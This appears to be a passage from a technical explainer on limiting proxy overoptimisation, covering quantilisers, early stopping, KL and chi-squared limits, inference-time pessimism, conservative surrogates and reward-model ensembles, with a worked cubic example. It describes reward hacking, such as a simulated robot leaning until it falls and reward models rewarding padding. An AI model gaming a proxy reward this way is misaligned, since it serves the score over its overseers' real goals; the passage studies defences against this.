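Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed quantilisation in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantiliser ranks candidates from an ordinary source by proxy value and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The source might be a language model before optimisation, or the actions a person would be likely to take. With q = 1 the quantiliser imitates the source, and as q shrinks it approaches a maximiser.

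The guarantee has a short proof. Let p(s) be the probability of candidate s under the source and Q(s) its probability under the quantiliser. Each candidate in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible, so Q(s) ≤ p(s)/q for every s. Now let c(s) be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of. Then

Σ Q(s)c(s) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(s)c(s)

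The expected harm from picking from the top 10% is therefore at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour, and from the top 1% at most a hundred times. MIRI adds that quantilisation is the best strategy among those with this protection. A strategy that stays within the limit however harm is distributed across the candidates can't give any candidate a probability above p(s)/q, and a quantiliser gives the highest-scoring candidates as much probability as this allows.

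Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. The density of its winner's rank, n·uⁿ⁻¹, never exceeds n, so its expected cost is at most n times the ordinary cost. But in the cubic example, the best of ten draws averages x = 1.54, while a random pick from the top 10% averages 1.75, so the quantiliser gets a higher proxy value for the same guarantee.

In the cubic example, the guarantee can be applied to the amount by which the line overrates a candidate. This amount averages 0.038 over ordinary candidates, so the average goal value is at least the average proxy value minus 0.038/q.

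| Fraction kept | Average proxy | Guaranteed average goal | Actual average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.49 | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| Top 1% | 2.27 | −1.5 | 1.68 |
| Top millionth | 4.21 | about −38,000 | −1.1 |

The guaranteed value is highest when q is about 9.5%. A developer could find this setting without any data on the tail, because a held-out test is enough to estimate the average overrating of ordinary candidates. The goal value at this setting is about 0.24 lower than the top 1% would have given.

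The guarantee depends on how harmful ordinary behaviour already is, since ten times that harm may be unacceptable. It also weakens when a system makes many choices. Ten separate picks from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely. If the harms from each action add up, the total is still at most ten times the ordinary total. But if the harm comes from a combination of actions, such as trades that are harmless individually but together crash a market, the limit is 10¹⁰ times the ordinary harm.

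Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined a further weakness of quantilisation. Suppose half of ordinary actions have an unmeasured benefit of 1,000 and the other half an equal unmeasured loss. These cancel on average, so ordinary behaviour looks safe. But if the harmful actions score slightly higher on the proxy, a quantiliser picks only those. Carey proved that if the proxy can both overrate and underrate actions without limit, only pure imitation of the source has any guarantee. If the proxy can overrate actions only by a limited amount, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than quantilisation.

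Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the source. The quantilisers learned to imitate the recordings with the highest proxy scores. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards, and a system that maximised the proxy leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers achieved a higher true reward than maximisers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the quantiliser that used the top 1% of recordings did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task for which the theoretical guarantee held. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the trained systems only approximated true quantilisers.

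*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses a fixed threshold instead of a fraction. Its agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays there. If 100 states pass the threshold and the reward signal is wrong in five of them, the agent has a 5% chance of ending up in one of those five, while a maximiser might do so every time. The designer has to supply δ, and the paper leaves open how an agent could choose it automatically.

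### Stopping early

An optimiser that improves the proxy step by step can stop before the goal begins to fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derived a rule for when to stop. They describe a policy (a system's way of acting) by how often it takes each action in each state. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The optimiser improves the proxy by moving the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches the boundary of what is possible, and then along the boundary.

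Suppose the direction of the true reward differs from that of the proxy by an angle of at most θ, and the policy is currently moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the angle between the movement and the true reward is φ + θ. Once this exceeds 90 degrees, the true reward may be falling. The proxy rises in proportion to cos φ, so the rule is to stop when

(gain in proxy per unit of distance) < sin θ · (length of the proxy's reward vector)

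If θ is 30 degrees, for example, the optimiser stops once the proxy rises less than half as fast as it would if movement were unconstrained.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

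A bound on θ that is too small may give no protection. The angle is also easy to underestimate, because this geometry weights rare and common states equally. In the cubic example, the line and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 over ordinary candidates, which corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees. On an even grid from x = −5 to x = 5, the angle is 53 degrees. A developer who estimated θ from held-out accuracy would therefore stop much too late. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ with an expensive but trustworthy evaluation of the true reward, such as expert judgement.

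### KL penalties

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning and found that it acted much like early stopping. A stronger penalty made the model settle at a lower KL divergence. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. They caution that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

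In the cubic example, the result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, β. An optimiser that maximises the average proxy value minus β times the KL divergence shifts the distribution by m = 0.85/β. With β = 0.36, the shift is close to ideal and the goal averages 1.35. With β = 0.2, the goal averages −0.23, which is worse than no optimisation, although the proxy average rises from 2.0 to 3.6. With β = 0.85, the penalty is too strong and the goal averages 0.80. Kwa and colleagues proved that even a strict KL limit may not prevent failure when errors are heavy-tailed.

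### Chi-squared limits

The chi-squared divergence is a stricter measure of how far optimisation has moved a distribution from p to Q:

χ² = Σ Q(y) · ( Q(y)/p(y) − 1 )

χ² divergence uses the probability ratio itself, while KL divergence uses the ratio's logarithm. Raising the probability of a single output from one in a million to one in a hundred adds less than 0.1 nats of KL divergence, but it adds about 100 to χ². A limit on χ² therefore restricts how much probability the optimiser can move to outputs that were very rare before optimisation, where a proxy is most likely to be wrong.

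Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used this to derive a guarantee from ordinary accuracy alone. Let r be the correlation between proxy and goal in the original distribution, and measure the gains in both in standard deviations of that distribution. Then

goal gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

This holds because the proxy is the sum of r times the goal and a remainder uncorrelated with the goal, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of distribution with divergence χ² can raise any quantity's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So at most √((1 − r²)·χ²) of the proxy's gain can come from the remainder, and the rest must come from the goal.

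The formula needs no assumption about where the errors lie, which makes it very cautious. The table applies it to the cubic example, with the original bell curve shifted by m.

| Shift m | KL divergence | χ² | Guaranteed average goal | Actual average goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 1.7 | 1.4 | 17 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| 2.38 | 2.8 | 287 | −0.03 | 1.35 |
| 3.0 | 4.5 | 8,102 | −8.5 | 1.20 |

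A developer who trusted only the guarantee would stop near m = 1.7 and get 1.20, compared with the 1.35 available at m = 2.38. The loss is modest, and the developer needs to know only r. The theorem guarantees that the goal has risen whenever the right-hand side is positive, but it doesn't guarantee that any improvement is possible.

Laidlaw and colleagues also changed what the limit applies to. The usual penalty compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation. They instead compared how often each policy reached a situation and took a given action in it, because small differences in action can add up over time. In one of their simulations, a policy gave a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than the original policy at each step, and the patient's glucose levels eventually moved far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons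 are equivalent.

The table shows the median true reward from five training runs, where higher is better. The units differ between rows.

| Task | Original policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
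| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a limit, optimisation made the true reward worse than the original policy's on every task. Most of the improvement over the usual penalty came from comparing situations instead of actions. For insulin dosing, a KL limit on situations and actions scored −48.9, almost as good as χ². On the pandemic task, a KL limit on situations alone gave the best result, −10.24. For the chatbot, χ² had only a small advantage, and the "true" reward was a larger reward model.

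These results also use the best of several penalty strengths, which the researchers could identify only because they could measure the true reward. Performance held up over a wider range of strengths with χ² and with limits on situations, so a developer who has to guess the strength is more likely to choose a good one.

### Restraint when choosing among answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used a χ² penalty to choose among a language model's answers, without further training. They proved that in the worst case, the shortfall of best-of-n from a good alternative grows at least roughly in proportion to ε√n, where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers. Sampling more answers tends to produce better ones, but also larger errors in the reward model's scores.

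Their method, inference-time pessimism, gives the second job to a separate setting, β. It multiplies the original probability of each answer y by

max( 0, (M(y) − λ)/β )

where the algorithm picks λ so that the new probabilities sum to 1. An answer's weight thus rises in a straight line with its score, whereas the corresponding KL penalty makes it rise exponentially. The algorithm estimates λ from n sample answers, then draws new ones and accepts each with a chance proportional to its weight.

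Let C be 1 plus the χ² divergence of the alternative with which the method has to compete. For random picks from the top 1%, for instance, C is 100. With enough samples, the shortfall is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

The expression does not contain n, so drawing more answers cannot push performance below this level. With the best setting, β = ε/√C, it is proportional to ε√C, and no algorithm can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Best-of-n can do no better than ε^(2/3) in general, even with the ideal n. If ε is 0.001, then ignoring constants, this is 0.01 for best-of-n, compared with 0.001 for the new method. In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy levelled off.

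The theorem assumes bounded rewards, but the rule for β also works well in the cubic example. There ε² is 0.015, so competing with the top 1% requires β = 0.012, and the average goal value is 1.64 however many candidates the system draws. Competing with the top millionth requires β = 0.00012, which lowers the average to about 1.0. At β = 0.000006 the average is close to zero. The method makes extra computation safe, but the developer still has to decide which top fraction to compete with. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal β depends on C and ε², which a developer may not know.

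### Lower scores for unfamiliar designs

Instead of restraining the optimiser, a developer can train the proxy to score unfamiliar candidates low. The conservative surrogates that did well on the Ant robot problem, known as conservative objective models, work this way. During training, a short gradient ascent from the recorded designs finds points that the current surrogate f overrates or might overrate. Training then minimises

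average of ½(f(x) − y)² over the data + α · (average of f over the search points − average of f over the data)

The first term is ordinary least squares. The second lowers predictions at the points the search reaches and raises them at the data points, so that f doesn't fall everywhere.

For a perfectly flexible surrogate with unlimited data, one can work out the result point by point. If p(x) is the density of the data and μ(x) that of the search points, setting the derivative to zero gives

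f(x) = G(x) − α · ( μ(x)/p(x) − 1 )

If the search reaches a design ten times as often as it appears in the data, its score falls by 9α points. The average reduction over the search points is α times the χ² divergence between search and data, so this kind of pessimism is closely related to the limits above. Where there are no data, the formula would lower the score without limit, and only the smoothness of the network and the length of training prevent this.

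The method helps only if the surrogate is flexible enough to lower its predictions in one region only. If the search points average x = 4 in the cubic example and α is 0.1, the penalty reduces the straight line's slope from 0.85 to 0.45. The largest x still has the highest score, so a search would choose the same candidate as before.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, criticise conservative models for a different reason. The first few steps of a search cover only a small part of the unfamiliar region, so the surrogate may still overrate designs further away. They propose a penalty that does not depend on where the search goes. It limits the surrogate's sharpness, which is the largest change in its average prediction when its parameters move by at most a distance ρ. For small ρ, this is approximately

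ρ · ‖gradient of the average prediction with respect to the parameters‖

The reasoning is that if the true function lies within this distance of the fitted one, and predictions barely change over that distance, the fitted predictions must be nearly right. Adding the penalty to existing methods improved most results, by up to 9.6%.

The argument assumes that the model can represent the true function, which an overly simple model cannot do. In the cubic example the penalty has no effect, because the x values average zero. The line's average prediction is therefore its intercept, and the gradient has a length of 1 whatever the slope. The penalty also concerns the average prediction, and a surrogate can have a stable average while its few highest scores vary widely.

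### Ensembles

Separately trained proxies tend to make similar predictions where data are plentiful and different ones elsewhere. A developer can use this by scoring each candidate with the lowest prediction, or with the average minus a penalty for how much the predictions differ.

In the cubic example, suppose five modellers each fit the correct cubic formula to their own 100 labels, and each x is scored by the lowest of their five estimates. The lowest of five independent normal estimates is on average 1.16 standard errors below the mean. This lowers the score by an average of 0.28 at x = 2 and about 2.6 at x = 4, where the data provide little information. The average lowest score peaks near x = 2.1, where the goal is 1.64, less than 0.1 below its maximum.

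If the five modellers fit straight lines instead, their predictions at x = 4 differ by much less. The lowest prediction averages about 2.9, while the true value is 0.8. The lowest prediction also keeps rising as x grows, so the search moves into the tail just as it would with a single line. Disagreement among an ensemble's members can reveal that they lack data, but not that they all share the wrong form.

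Experiments with reward models fit this pattern. Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), used a synthetic gold model, as Gao and colleagues had. Conservative scoring with an ensemble practically eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, it reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining seed rather than only in fine-tuning seed. But even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors on some features. If every member has learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, the lowest score will still favour padding.

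Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built on, which suggests another source of shared error. Ensemble members built on different base models would probably agree less often about extreme answers, though this would not help with mistakes in the preference data. Kim and colleagues also caution that the uncertainty estimates of neural ensembles can be unreliable in practice. Gaussian processes, a statistical method with better-founded estimates, become too slow for large datasets because the computation they require grows with the cube of the number of examples.

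### How much restraint

All these remedies can give up real gains. If the goal in the running example really were 0.85x, the best of a million candidates would be worth about 4.1, and a quantiliser that picked from the top 10% would get only 1.5. Such losses are likely in offline design, where the best candidates often lie beyond the data. How much restraint gives up depends on how wrong the proxy is in the tail, which the developer doesn't know.

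The guarantees partly avoid this problem because they use averages over ordinary cases, such as the average overrating, the correlation r or the squared error ε². In the cubic example, the rules above stop well before the goal collapses if they use the exact values. In practice, though, a developer has to estimate these values from a finite sample. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 is overrated by 1,000 points. This adds 0.01 to the average overrating and 10 to the average squared error, but a test of 1,000 candidates would miss it 99% of the time, and the developer would then calculate a guarantee from the wrong numbers.

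Quantilisation handles this better than the others because part of its protection requires no estimate. Whatever the defect is, a quantiliser with q = 10% picks such a candidate at most once in 10,000 choices, while a maximiser might pick it every time. Whether once in 10,000 is rare enough depends on how much damage a single mistake can do.

Measuring the goal directly gives better information. A developer can gradually increase the selection pressure while checking the selected candidates, for instance with Ma and Zhao's winner audits, or tie the limit to the amount of preference data, as the theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests. A setting found this way may not carry over to other tasks. Huang and colleagues point out that the n at which best-of-n starts to do harm may be impossible to know for an individual prompt, and an average over many prompts can't show which ones fail early.

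When bad results are easy to discard, too little restraint may waste only a few experiments. Karwowski and colleagues recommend their stopping rule mainly for cases where the true reward must not fall, since ordinary optimisation often achieves a higher true reward.
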